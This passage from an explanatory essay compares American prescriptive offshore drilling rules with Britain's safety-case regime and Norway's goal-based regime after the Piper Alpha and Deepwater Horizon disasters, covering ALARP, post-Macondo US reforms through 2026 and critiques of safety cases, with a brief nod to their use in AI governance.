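# Prescriptive rules or safety cases: the offshore regulation debate after Deepwater Horizon and its use in AI governance

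## How the United States, Britain and Norway regulated offshore safety

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo exploration well, in nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out. Gas reached the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and caught fire. Eleven people died and the rig sank. Oil ran into the Gulf for almost three months, an estimated 170 million gallons (*Senate Hearing 112-1*), making it the largest spill in American history. In *Lessons Learned*, the presidential inquiry (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) traced the blowout to decisions that saved time and money, which BP and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton made without fully understanding the risks. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), was not required to review the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the explosion.

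The Deepwater Horizon accident raised the question of how a state should regulate an industry that understands its own dangers better than the state does. The United States had relied on detailed rules. Since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, Britain had required each company to submit a safety case, a document arguing to a regulator that its installation was safe enough. Norway set goals in law and required no such document. Writers on the governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) have since used the safety case as a precedent, so how it works offshore now matters outside the oil industry.

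### Two ways of writing a safety rule

Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator specifies which equipment, tests or procedures a company must use, and inspectors check compliance. *Consequences of Macondo* (McAndrews, 2011) lists several examples from a federal rule issued in October 2010, after the accident. One requires every floating drilling rig to have a remotely operated vehicle, with a trained crew, that can close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal a well in an emergency. An inspector can check by direct observation whether a rig meets such a requirement.

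Goal-based regulation sets a safety outcome or duty in law and leaves the company to choose and justify the means. In Britain, for example, there must be no unplanned escape of fluids from a well so far as is reasonably practicable (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The duty does not mention particular equipment, such as valves or vehicles, so an inspector enforcing it has to judge whether the company's design, cement and tests are good enough.

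The choice also affects who feels responsible for safety. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian certification body, compared the American and Norwegian rules after the accident. It concluded, according to Oilfield Technology's *Norwegian vs. US drilling regimes* (2010), that prescriptive rules in practice set the lowest acceptable level of safety, and that the agency may end up feeling most responsible for confirming that this level is met. Under goal-based rules, that responsibility falls on the owner or operator. Actual regimes mix the two approaches. British law still prescribes some things, such as how often companies must examine lifting equipment, and American law in 2010 contained some broad duties.

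### The American regime in 2010

MMS wrote specific requirements for equipment and operations and then audited companies against them. According to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), such rules often took years to write and usually responded to a past event, so they lagged behind the technology. Drilling had moved into much deeper water while the agency's funding and technical staff had stayed flat or shrunk. MMS had about one inspector for every five offshore facilities in the Pacific region, but about one for every 54 in the Gulf of Mexico, where most of the work was.

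According to McAndrews, 55 inspectors covered the Gulf, and in 2009 they carried out 614 drilling inspections and 3,862 production inspections. They worked from checklists that set the response to each failed item, from a written warning to an order to shut in a piece of equipment or a whole platform. The checklists omitted a good deal, which was largely left to the companies. For example, federal rules did not require the pressure test that went wrong at Macondo or specify how to do it.

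The broad duties did little to fill such gaps. Operators had to work "in a safe and workmanlike manner", and statute required them to use the best available and safest technology where it was economically feasible. But the regulations generally treated compliance with the regulations as use of the best technology, which made the second duty nearly circular. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, reports, for example, that MMS urged leaseholders in a 2000 safety alert to fit a backup system for activating subsea blowout preventers, which it described as an essential component. MMS could not enforce this because no regulation required it.

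Safety management, meaning a company's own system for finding hazards and controlling change, was voluntary. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the staff version of the same investigation, recounts the history. MMS proposed a management programme in 1991, then asked companies to adopt an industry standard instead and monitored their adoption of it for more than a decade. In 2006 it published a study of 310 incidents and linked most of them to four weaknesses that such a programme should catch, including poor hazard analysis and control of change. It then moved again towards a binding rule. At a workshop in September 2009, seven months before the Macondo blowout, an industry committee that included BP compared the proposed rule to a hurricane and argued that voluntary programmes were working.

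Besides regulating safety, MMS had sold offshore leases and collected the royalties since its creation in 1982. The National Commission, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, wrote that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its safety mandate. Prescriptive rules alone can't be blamed for what the regulator missed. MMS was also short of staff and expertise and had a stake in the drilling, and any of these problems could have weakened a goal-based regime as well.

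### Britain before and after Piper Alpha

Britain had already tried something close to the American system. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) begins its account in 1964, when the government copied its onshore licences for use at sea and told companies to follow an industry code. In December 1965 the rig Sea Gem sank, killing thirteen people. The inquiry called for statutory rules with real penalties, citing the United States as a country that had them. Parliament passed an enabling act in 1971, but officials took until 1980 to finish eleven sets of regulations. The rules on well control came last, after several of the largest North Sea fields had begun producing.

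Onshore, Britain moved away from detailed rules. A committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that the country had too much detailed safety law, and that this led people to regard safety as the government's responsibility. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 placed a general duty on employers to control risk so far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not a specific rule applied, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) became the single regulator. Offshore, the Department of Energy remained the inspector and enforced both the old detailed rules and parts of the new act. It also issued exploration licences, so it combined the same two roles as MMS. A committee reviewed this arrangement in 1980 and left it in place, although two dissenting members warned of "shared values" between regulator and industry.

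On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform run by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 men. The system of written work permits had failed between shifts, so workers started equipment before its maintenance was finished, and gas escaped. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, later wrote in his account of the case that crews had operated the permit system "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

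Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, only weeks before the disaster. Cullen found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. His more fundamental objection was to prescriptive regulations, which he thought encouraged a compliance mentality and dealt poorly with dangers that arise when several components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha.

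Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted at once (Barrell, 1992). The first was that the operator of every installation should submit a safety case to the regulator. Another was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to a new division of HSE. The argument against detailed rules in the Commons debate was that offshore work was too varied for anyone to prescribe every procedure, and that trying to do so would obstruct new safety technology (Hansard, 1991). The regulator would instead probe each company's assessments, audit its monitoring and test the results.

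The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992 and took effect, with transitional provisions, from 31 May 1993. Between 1995 and 1998 Parliament and HSE replaced most of the old detailed rules with goal-based ones. New safety case regulations in 2005 cut some of the paperwork. A third set in 2015 implemented a European directive prompted by Macondo and made HSE and the energy ministry joint regulators. Thompson and Taylor calculate that the set had by then grown from 17 regulations to 41, so a goal-based regime can also accumulate detail.

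### From hazard to accepted safety case

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and gives the evidence for each step. Britain has a full safety case regime, because an installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The duty holder, which is the company legally responsible for the installation, writes the safety case.

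A safety case begins with the events that could kill many people. The 1992 regulations listed fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances, major structural damage, helicopter collisions, diving accidents and anything else that might kill or seriously injure five or more people. The 2015 version adds loss of well control and major environmental damage, and removes helicopter collisions. Suppose the duty holder finds that gas could leak from a compressor near the crew's living quarters.

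It then estimates how likely the leak is, how likely the gas is to ignite, and who would be within reach of the blast. Early safety cases relied heavily on numerical models built by outside consultants. HSE's later guidance reserves full quantification for problems where both risk and complexity are high, and allows rougher judgement elsewhere.

The company then describes the controls and explains why it considers them sufficient. For the compressor, these might be gas detectors, automatic shut-off valves, a blast wall, and a refuge where the crew can survive until evacuation. The safety case must also cover how the company is organised, including who maintains the valves, how one shift hands over to the next, and how the company audits itself. A list of equipment would not have revealed that crews on Piper Alpha ignored the written permit system.

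The duty holder submits the safety case, and HSE's specialists in wells, structures, fire and other fields assess it. They can accept it or press for improvements. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board stresses that the duty holder, not the state, remains responsible for safe operation after acceptance. Acceptance means that the case proposes good practice for the hazards it identifies, and the regulator then holds the duty holder to it. A duty holder that departs from the procedures in its accepted case can face criminal liability.

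After that, Cullen wanted two layers of audit. The operator would regularly check that people followed the management system, while the regulator would review a selection of those audits, run its own where it saw fit, and inspect the installation. The safety case must change as the installation does, and HSE must accept it again if a revision makes it materially different. The 1992 regulations also required a fresh submission every three years, but HSE saw diminishing returns, and the 2005 regulations replaced this with a thorough review every five years. They also required the company to summarise how it had consulted the workforce.

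### ALARP, with a worked example

Britain requires duty holders to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They must at least follow current good practice, and cannot use a calculation to justify doing less. Beyond that minimum, cost is given less weight as the risk rises. Britain also sets upper limits on tolerable risk, though some critics consider these limits too lenient.

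A calculation with invented figures shows how the test applies to the blast wall. The wall would protect 120 workers, lowering each worker's yearly risk of death from this hazard from 2 in 10,000 to 0.5 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.00015. The platform has 20 years left, and each death averted is valued at £2 million. The disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit the cost must exceed to be grossly disproportionate, is 5.

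- Deaths averted: 120 × 0.00015 × 20 = 0.36
- Value of the benefit: 0.36 × £2 million = £720,000
- Highest cost the company must bear: £720,000 × 5 = £3.6 million

So the company must build a £3 million wall, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any wall costing more than £720,000. It may refuse to build a £6 million wall, provided no cheaper measure would give most of the same protection.

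The answer depends a lot on the inputs. With a factor of 2, the ceiling drops to £1.44 million and the £3 million wall is no longer compulsory. With a factor of 5 but only five years of production left, the ceiling drops to £900,000. HSE likewise accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although partial upgrades may be. The risk estimate is usually the least certain input, and it comes from the company that will pay for the wall, so a regulator needs enough expertise to challenge the calculation. This simple version also leaves out injuries, pollution and the loss of the platform, any of which would strengthen the case for building the wall.

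### Norway's different route

Norway abandoned prescriptive rules after accidents of its own, including a 1977 blowout in the Ekofisk field and the 1980 capsizing of the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating hotel for oil workers, which killed 123 of the 212 people on board. Its regime is based on internal control, the principle that each company must ensure that its own activities comply with the law. The regulations are mostly functional, meaning that they state what a barrier against an accident must achieve and let the operator and other participants decide how to achieve it.

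Guidelines from Norway's regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, recommend technical standards such as NORSOK D-010, which covers well integrity, cementing and the testing of blowout preventers. A company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume that it has met the requirement. If it uses another method, it must document that the result is equally safe. Industry and regulators often review the standards together, so the standards can change without new legislation.

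The operator still needs the Authority's consent before drilling, and the National Academies report that the Authority withholds it from companies that lack the expertise for their drilling plan. The drilling contractor separately needs an "acknowledgement of compliance" covering its equipment, personnel and safety management. The Authority chose the words "consent" over "approval" and "supervision" over "inspection" because it did not want to guarantee a company's safety. It does make unannounced audits, sometimes with outside experts.

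Norway's system relies on considerable trust between companies and the state, and on the unions. Britain also has arrangements for three-way cooperation between the regulator, industry and workforce. Offshore workers in the United States had no comparable legal voice.

Norway differs from Britain most clearly in what the regulator must agree to. HSE accepts a safety case, a comprehensive argument about one installation, which the company keeps up to date for as long as the installation operates. The Norwegian authority consents to an activity and acknowledges the fitness of a rig, and no single document has the safety case's legal role. Norwegian regulations, which do not mention ALARP, require the solution that gives the best results unless its cost is "significantly disproportionate" to the risk it removes, whereas the British term is "grossly disproportionate". The two countries differ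 less over standards. HSE publishes no list of approved ones, but its codes of practice work much like the Norwegian guidelines, because a company may follow them or show that its alternative is as good.

American accounts after Macondo tended to blur the British and Norwegian regimes. The National Commission recommended something like "the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea", a sea that Britain and Norway share, and the Coast Guard used nearly the same phrase. DNV had compared the American rules with Norway's at the request of the Norwegian oil industry. When it later advised the United States, it recommended goal-based regulation with mandatory safety cases, which were a British requirement.

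## The case for an American safety case regime, and what was adopted instead

Americans who wanted safety cases after Macondo argued that written rules could not keep up with deepwater drilling. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that federal oversight had fallen behind both the technology and the structure of the industry. Operators increasingly hired specialist contractors for safety-critical work, but MMS did not change its oversight to make those contractors more accountable. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* quotes the Commission's finding that, on many critical matters, the federal rules did not account for the particular challenges of deep water or "were silent altogether".

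Advocates also argued, as Cullen had, that compliance takes the place of thinking about risk. A company that equates safety with obeying the rules has little reason to look for a danger that no rule mentions. The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo. Each had a less risky alternative, and seven saved time. For example, centralisers hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the space around it, and BP did not wait for more of the preferred design. It also did not run the log that would have evaluated the finished cement. MMS approved one of the nine decisions, to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed. Most were choices about one well at one moment, and a regulator could hardly write a rule for each in advance.

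The company that designs and runs an installation knows it better than any inspector does, so advocates concluded that the company should have to work out what could go wrong and convince the regulator. Macondo complicates this argument, because BP and its contractors had the knowledge, or could have got it, and did not use it. The argument therefore works only if someone outside the company checks that the company has done the analysis and is acting on it.

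### What the National Commission recommended

In January 2011 the Commission recommended that the Department of the Interior, which regulates drilling in federal waters, develop a risk-based approach specific to each facility, "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". It wanted safety cases to supplement the existing prescriptive rules, which it said should be strengthened to be at least as rigorous as those of other oil-producing countries. DNV likewise proposed combining performance goals with prescriptive rules.

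Operators would at first have written safety cases only for high-risk work: wells in more than 5,000 feet of water, areas with complex geology, and frontier regions such as the Arctic. Macondo was slightly too shallow to meet the depth threshold, but the regulator might have included it because of its geology. The safety case would have been part of the operator's exploration and production plans, so the regulator would in effect have had to judge it when approving or denying permits under those plans.

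The Commission also wanted a regulator capable of judging safety cases. It proposed an independent safety agency inside Interior. The President would appoint its director for five or six years, its pay scales would be like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and industry fees would fund it. At the time, companies paid about $10 million a year in inspection fees, roughly 3 per cent of the existing regulator's budget. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, the Commission's co-chairman, recommended the North Sea approach at an industry conference in Houston that March and asked oil executives to support the Obama administration's request for $358 million in extra funding for the regulator.

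Some reformers disagreed, including the Center for Progressive Reform, which argued in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* that the British system was wrong-headed. But the National Academies also favoured moving from mainly prescriptive rules to regulation by safety goals.

### Five features of a working regime

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, thought the Commission's proposal had stalled partly because Americans misunderstood it. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), a paper based on a talk to American regulators, he described five features of a mature safety case regime, drawing on Britain and Australia, and compared each with American practice.

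A safety case regime needs a hazard-management framework, and the United States already had one. Federal rules for onshore refineries and chemical plants required a "process hazard analysis" very similar to the one in a safety case. SEMS, the management programme that the Interior Department made compulsory offshore in 2010, contained a less detailed version.

The company must then make its case to the regulator, which accepts or rejects it. The United States had no such requirement, onshore or offshore. Companies produced hazard plans, but no regulator judged them before work began.

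A safety case regime depends on a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator. Hopkins warned that without one, safety cases would be accepted without real scrutiny. His example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006 after the Air Force had approved its safety case internally. Regulators must also audit against the safety case, going on board to check that each control works as described. They must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, which requires much higher salaries for regulators. Hopkins doubted that the American offshore regulator intended to engage companies in this way.

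Workers must take part too, both in writing the safety case and in the regulator's site audits. American onshore rules required companies to consult employees about hazard analysis. Offshore, the first version of SEMS had no such requirement, but a revision due to take effect in June 2013 added one. Hopkins found no requirement for offshore inspectors to consult workers' representatives.

The last feature is a general duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The United States formally had general duties, but Hopkins considered them too weak or too little used. On his account, the country had the first feature and part of the fourth but lacked those that give a regulator leverage over a company's own analysis.

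Hopkins also argued that safety case regimes still involve prescription, contrary to a common American belief. A company must state in its safety case which technical standards it will follow, and the regulator can then enforce them. The regulator can also challenge a poor choice of standard. Government can still write its own rules, for example on which incidents companies must report.

### What a general duty changes

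American workplace safety law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are "causing or are likely to cause" death or serious harm. This standard works for hazards that are already injuring people but works badly for major accidents, because dangerous plants rely on several layers of protection, and losing one layer rarely makes an accident likely.

Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every hundred times it is needed. All three fail together once in a million times. If the company removes one safeguard, the other two fail together once in 10,000 times. The risk has grown a hundredfold, but an accident remains unlikely, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach of the American duty. Under a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, the regulator would only need to show that the safeguard was reasonably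 practicable, and it would have a strong case if the safeguard is normal good practice in the industry.

Because of this weakness, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most onshore workplaces, relies heavily on specific standards. Companies can then dispute whether a standard applies to them. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. OSHA imposed $21 million in fines, and in late 2009 it proposed a further $87 million because BP had failed to take certain measures to reduce risk.

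One dispute concerned relief valves, which open to release pressure before equipment bursts. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, had published a performance standard for them as a "recommended practice". BP agreed to follow it for new valves but not for existing ones because, it said, a recommendation was not mandatory. OSHA replied that the standard was generally accepted good engineering practice, which BP had to follow. BP answered that most existing relief valves in American refineries did not meet the standard, so it could not be generally accepted.

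The argument concerned the legal status of a document. Hopkins argued that under a general duty, BP would have had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and a technicality about the standard would not have helped it. BP might still have won on some of the valves, since upgrading old plant is not always reasonably practicable. But it would have needed evidence of how dangerous the valves were and what replacing them would cost.

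The statute governing American offshore drilling also contains a general duty, and its wording is stricter because leaseholders must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards whether or not harm is likely. Hopkins thought no company could escape liability under it after an accident like Macondo. But he knew of no suggestion that the government prosecute BP under this provision, and he described it as apparently a dead letter.

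### A management system in place of a safety case

Congress came closest to adopting safety cases in July 2010, before the Commission had reported. The House of Representatives passed H.R. 3534, a broad bill on federal energy resources that would have required a safety case with each new application for an offshore drilling permit, but the Senate did not pass it.

The Interior Department reorganised the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), without waiting for Congress. In May 2010 Secretary Ken Salazar announced a plan to separate its leasing, safety and revenue collection work (*Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*). The revenue office separated from the agency that year, and in October 2011 the rest split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

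The National Commission considered Salazar's plan a significant improvement but thought it left safety officials too exposed to pressure for more production and revenue. It wanted Congress to write the safety agency into law and make the reorganisation permanent. Instead, the division rested on Salazar's orders, which a later Secretary could replace.

Interior issued the SEMS rule in October 2010, making the previously voluntary API standard compulsory. The rule requires each operator to run a documented programme for analysing hazards and managing its operations safely. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the 2013 revision, known as SEMS II, added protections for workers, including the authority to stop unsafe work, a plan for employee participation and a way to report unsafe conditions. It also required companies to use accredited, independent auditors.

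SEMS requires a company to think about much the same things as a safety case does, but the company does not have to persuade the regulator that its programme is good enough before it drills. BSEE did not plan to make up for this with frequent audits. "We will do very few audits ourselves," its director, James Watson, said in December 2012, in remarks that Hopkins quotes from a newspaper columnist. His reason was that companies that relied on the government would not take charge of their own safety.

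Britain's Robens committee had expressed a similar worry in 1972. But the British response left the company responsible and gave it a regulator that would question its reasoning. Watson's approach also left the company responsible, but largely omitted the regulator's questioning. Independent auditors could do some of that questioning, although they could not withhold permission to operate.

### More prescription, and the Chemical Safety Board's criticism

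The largest rule that followed was mostly prescriptive. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) proposed it in April 2015, describing it as one of the most substantial in the history of American offshore safety, and issued the final version in April 2016. According to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), the rule strengthened requirements for blowout preventers and well design, and incorporated several industry standards. It partly met the Commission's call for tougher prescriptive rules, but did not add the safety case that the Commission had also wanted.

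In the same month, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board released its staff's draft findings on American offshore regulation. Many of the risk-management policies that BP and Transocean had before the accident would have satisfied the new federal requirements. Both companies' policies went beyond the regulations of the time, but the companies had not put them into practice at Macondo. The investigators also cited a BSEE audit which found that some companies still put more effort into documenting compliance than into managing risk, and they wrote that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf.

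The Board traced the problem to what SEMS left out. SEMS set no target such as ALARP, so a company could complete every required activity without reducing its risk to any particular level. It also gave too little responsibility to the drilling contractor, which has primary control of the danger while drilling is under way. At Macondo most of the people on the rig worked for Transocean, not BP. BSEE's 2015 proposal had contained some wording like ALARP, but the Board still recommended a much broader change:

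- Companies would have to document that they had reduced major risks as low as reasonably practicable and that their safeguards worked.
- BSEE would gain explicit authority to assess those documents and practices proactively, and more staff with the expertise to do it.
- Workers would elect safety representatives and take part in discussions with the regulator and the industry.

The finding about BP and Transocean's policies is strong evidence against relying on a management system that exists mainly on paper. It is weaker evidence for a safety case, because if the law had required one, the two companies could have written good policies into it and ignored them in the same way. The Board's argument depends on its other recommendations, under which a regulator with enough staff would examine the documents and then check what crews did.

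Interior did not adopt a safety case regime. It revised the well control rule in 2019, under President Trump, and again in 2023, under President Biden. The 2019 version kept most of the 2016 rule but changed some requirements, including those on cementing and real-time monitoring. In February 2026 BSEE proposed narrow changes to the 2023 version. The deadline for operators to begin analysing why a blowout preventer component had failed would return from 90 days to the 120 allowed under the 2019 rule. Operators would also no longer have to send BSEE certain duplicate failure reports, or routinely submit the qualifications of the independent experts who verify their equipment. BSEE expected no harm to safety and estimated that the industry would save about $43,000 a year.

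### The 2026 merger and the Arctic proposal

The division of the old agency lasted until 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order on 10 July merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Under the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, SEMS, the well control rules and the other post-Macondo regulations remained in force. The office that collects royalties stayed separate, so the merger did not fully recreate MMS.

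Interior's main reason for combining the two bureaus was efficiency. They had duplicate leadership, computer systems and support staff, and already shared regional offices. Interior argued that one agency could move experts where it needed them and consider safety across the whole life of a project. Early reactions from industry were largely positive, according to Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*.

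Critics feared a return of the old conflict of interest. Senior Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate the reorganization. The Democrats wrote that Interior might be "collapsing the firewall" between resource development and independent safety oversight (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The environmental group NRDC made a similar objection in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. Some people who had investigated the old regime also warned of trouble, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson 2026).

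The order answers this objection by stating that reviews of the disaster found its root causes mainly in the companies' operational failures, not in the organisation of MMS. This is only partly accurate, because the National Commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes but also found that the agency's double role had confused its goals and made it more open to outside pressure. Some of that pressure came from the demand for lease revenue, which keeping the royalty office separate may reduce. The rest came from companies that wanted faster permits and wider access, and the merged agency will face it directly. The order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Much will depend on the agency's internal lines of authority for safety enforcement, which its director has nine months to settle.

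The new agency's first major proposal concerned the Arctic, one of the places where the Commission had wanted safety cases to begin. On 3 August 2026, Interior proposed to loosen a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling there, which it had developed after Shell's failed Arctic campaigns (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). It was the second Trump administration attempt to relax these requirements (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The public had until 5 October to comment (Department of the Interior, 2026).

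The 2016 rule requires a company using a mobile rig to have a second rig close enough to drill a relief well before the winter ice returns. Crews use a relief well to plug a blown-out well from below. Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026), which the outlet labels AI-drafted, reports that changes to the rule would let companies install a device on the seabed to seal the well instead. Interior presented the changes as more flexible ways to comply and said it would keep the power to impose extra safeguards.

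The industry's argument for the change resembles the one advocates make for safety cases. In the *NOIA Statement on Department of the Interior's Proposed Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* (2026), the president of the National Ocean Industries Association argued that "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all standards" risk locking in outdated methods and discourage innovation. But Interior's summary of the proposal includes no requirement for a safety case alongside the new flexibility. According to Alaska News, Interior estimated that the proposal would save up to $161.3 million a year, almost all of it from the relief rig change, but did not quantify the safety benefit that would be lost. A British duty holder that wanted to drop such a safeguard would have to persuade the regulator that the remaining risk was still ALARP, which would require at least a rough estimate of that risk.

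## The case against, and the evidence on results

Some oil companies feared that safety cases would delay new wells. Rena Steinzor, then a law professor at the University of Maryland and president of the Center for Progressive Reform, thought Britain's safety case system left too much to the companies. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she argued that the United States should not adopt safety cases at all.

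### Secrecy and tolerable risk

British safety cases are confidential. According to Steinzor, only senior managers, consultants, the assigned official and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative may read one in full. American pollution permits, which she considered the nearest equivalent, are always open to the public. Britain also had no offshore counterpart to the Government Accountability Office, so hardly anyone outside the industry and HSE could judge the quality of the documents. This is a fair objection to British practice, but Congress could have adopted safety cases and required companies to publish them with sensitive details removed.

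Steinzor also thought that Britain tolerated too much risk. She cited two figures from HSE's guidance, a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for an individual worker and a value of £1 million (about $1.6 million) for each life saved. The American Environmental Protection Agency then valued a life at $8.8 million, and two American statutes that protect the general public allow a risk of no more than 1 in a million.

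The figure of 1 in 1,000 a year is the "maximum tolerable risk" in the guidance that Steinzor quotes in a footnote, and a company below it must still reduce risk until it is ALARP. The ceiling is still high, since a worker who spent 45 years at that level would have about a 4.4 per cent chance of dying on the job. American workplace law is a closer comparison than the statutes protecting the public. Steinzor reports OSHA's estimate that its limit for benzene left a risk of up to 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent, over 45 years of exposure. On that comparison, the British ceiling allows about four times as much risk, rather than a thousand times as much.

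A company could also have to spend more than £1 million per death averted. Steinzor's own summary of the guidance mentions a multiplier of six, which could raise the maximum to £6 million, or about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American agency's figure.

Hopkins (2015), in *The Need for a General Duty of Care*, replies more broadly that a company cannot simply choose its own acceptable level of risk. HSE championed cost-benefit calculations when offshore safety cases began, but it has come to rely more on good industry practice, and the courts have never endorsed a calculation based on an assumed value of life. Hopkins disliked these calculations as much as Steinzor did. Hopkins observed that economists put a lower value on life in poorer countries, so a pipeline company that followed their figures could justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria than in Japan.

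### Consultants, inspectors and the BP question

Steinzor cites a consultant's estimate that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform was 390 to 610 pages long. Specialists far from the rig do the calculations, so she doubted that the document had much effect on whether crews maintained their equipment or knew how to use it. Thompson and Taylor, who worked within the system as consultants at the firm that supplied her estimate, made much the same complaint in 2018. They described safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, with entries on room temperature and washbasins, and saw a drift towards box-ticking, the fault Cullen had found in prescriptive rules. They still thought that writing a safety case during design makes an installation safer, and they proposed a shorter version for the workforce.

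Staffing was another objection. The Gulf had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, or roughly 63 facilities each. Britain had about one inspector for every three installations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety*. At the British ratio, the Gulf would have needed more than 1,100 inspectors, and Steinzor predicted that Congress would not pay for a large expansion.

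Hopkins concedes much of this objection by calling for a competent regulator. The National Commission's plan would have needed fewer staff than Steinzor's ratio implies, because it began with high-risk wells and most Gulf platforms stand in shallow water. But the staff would have had to be engineers able to argue with BP's engineers, and the agency was also short of people with that expertise.

Steinzor's most awkward question for supporters of safety cases was why BP failed so badly in the Gulf if writing them gives a company a culture of safety. BP was one of the biggest operators in the North Sea and had long experience writing safety cases. Steinzor considered whether such a sprawling company might manage each region differently, but doubted it because journalists had found that BP's London headquarters imposed cost cuts everywhere.

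A simpler answer is that BP did what each regulator made it do. Hopkins (2013) wrote in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* that many operators analyse their hazards properly only when a capable regulator judges the results. BP's record therefore counts heavily against the claim that safety cases transform a company, but much less against the claim that they help a regulator restrain one.

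Instead of safety cases, Steinzor wanted the government to mandate the best available "failsafe" technology and the training to use it. Compliance documents would be open to public interest groups, insurers and investors. Above all, she wanted the Justice Department to bring civil and criminal cases that companies could not absorb as a cost of business.

BP has put its total payouts for Macondo at $67 billion, according to the National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023). But few operators could pay that much, and a company that underestimates its chance of a blowout will also underestimate its expected liability. Better equipment might have sealed the well, but an equipment mandate would not have covered most of the nine decisions the National Commission listed.

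### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A company that sets out to argue that its rig is safe will collect evidence that it is, and may miss the fault that would prove it wrong. In a mailing-list post headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias and that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise. She thought that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better.

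Her main example was the crash of the Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his warning that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the crash to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

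Hopkins drew a different lesson, because the Air Force had approved the safety case itself, at a "customer acceptance conference", and no independent regulator had the chance to find the errors. Peter Wilkinson, who had worked on Britain's offshore regime at HSE, took a similar view in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argued that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously because the people who write them are prone to bias. He added that prescriptive rules also rest on an untested assumption, that following them ensures safety.

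Both readings of the Nimrod can be right. Bias may explain how the errors got into the document, and the lack of a regulator may explain why they stayed there. But the Nimrod case cannot show that an outside reviewer would have caught them, and Leveson worried that reviewers are biased too. Among specialists in safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call confirmation bias a credible objection, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that producing a safety case free of it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. A regulator can reduce the danger by telling its specialists to look for ways the argument fails, but this takes more time and skill than checking that the document is complete.

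### What British inspectors found

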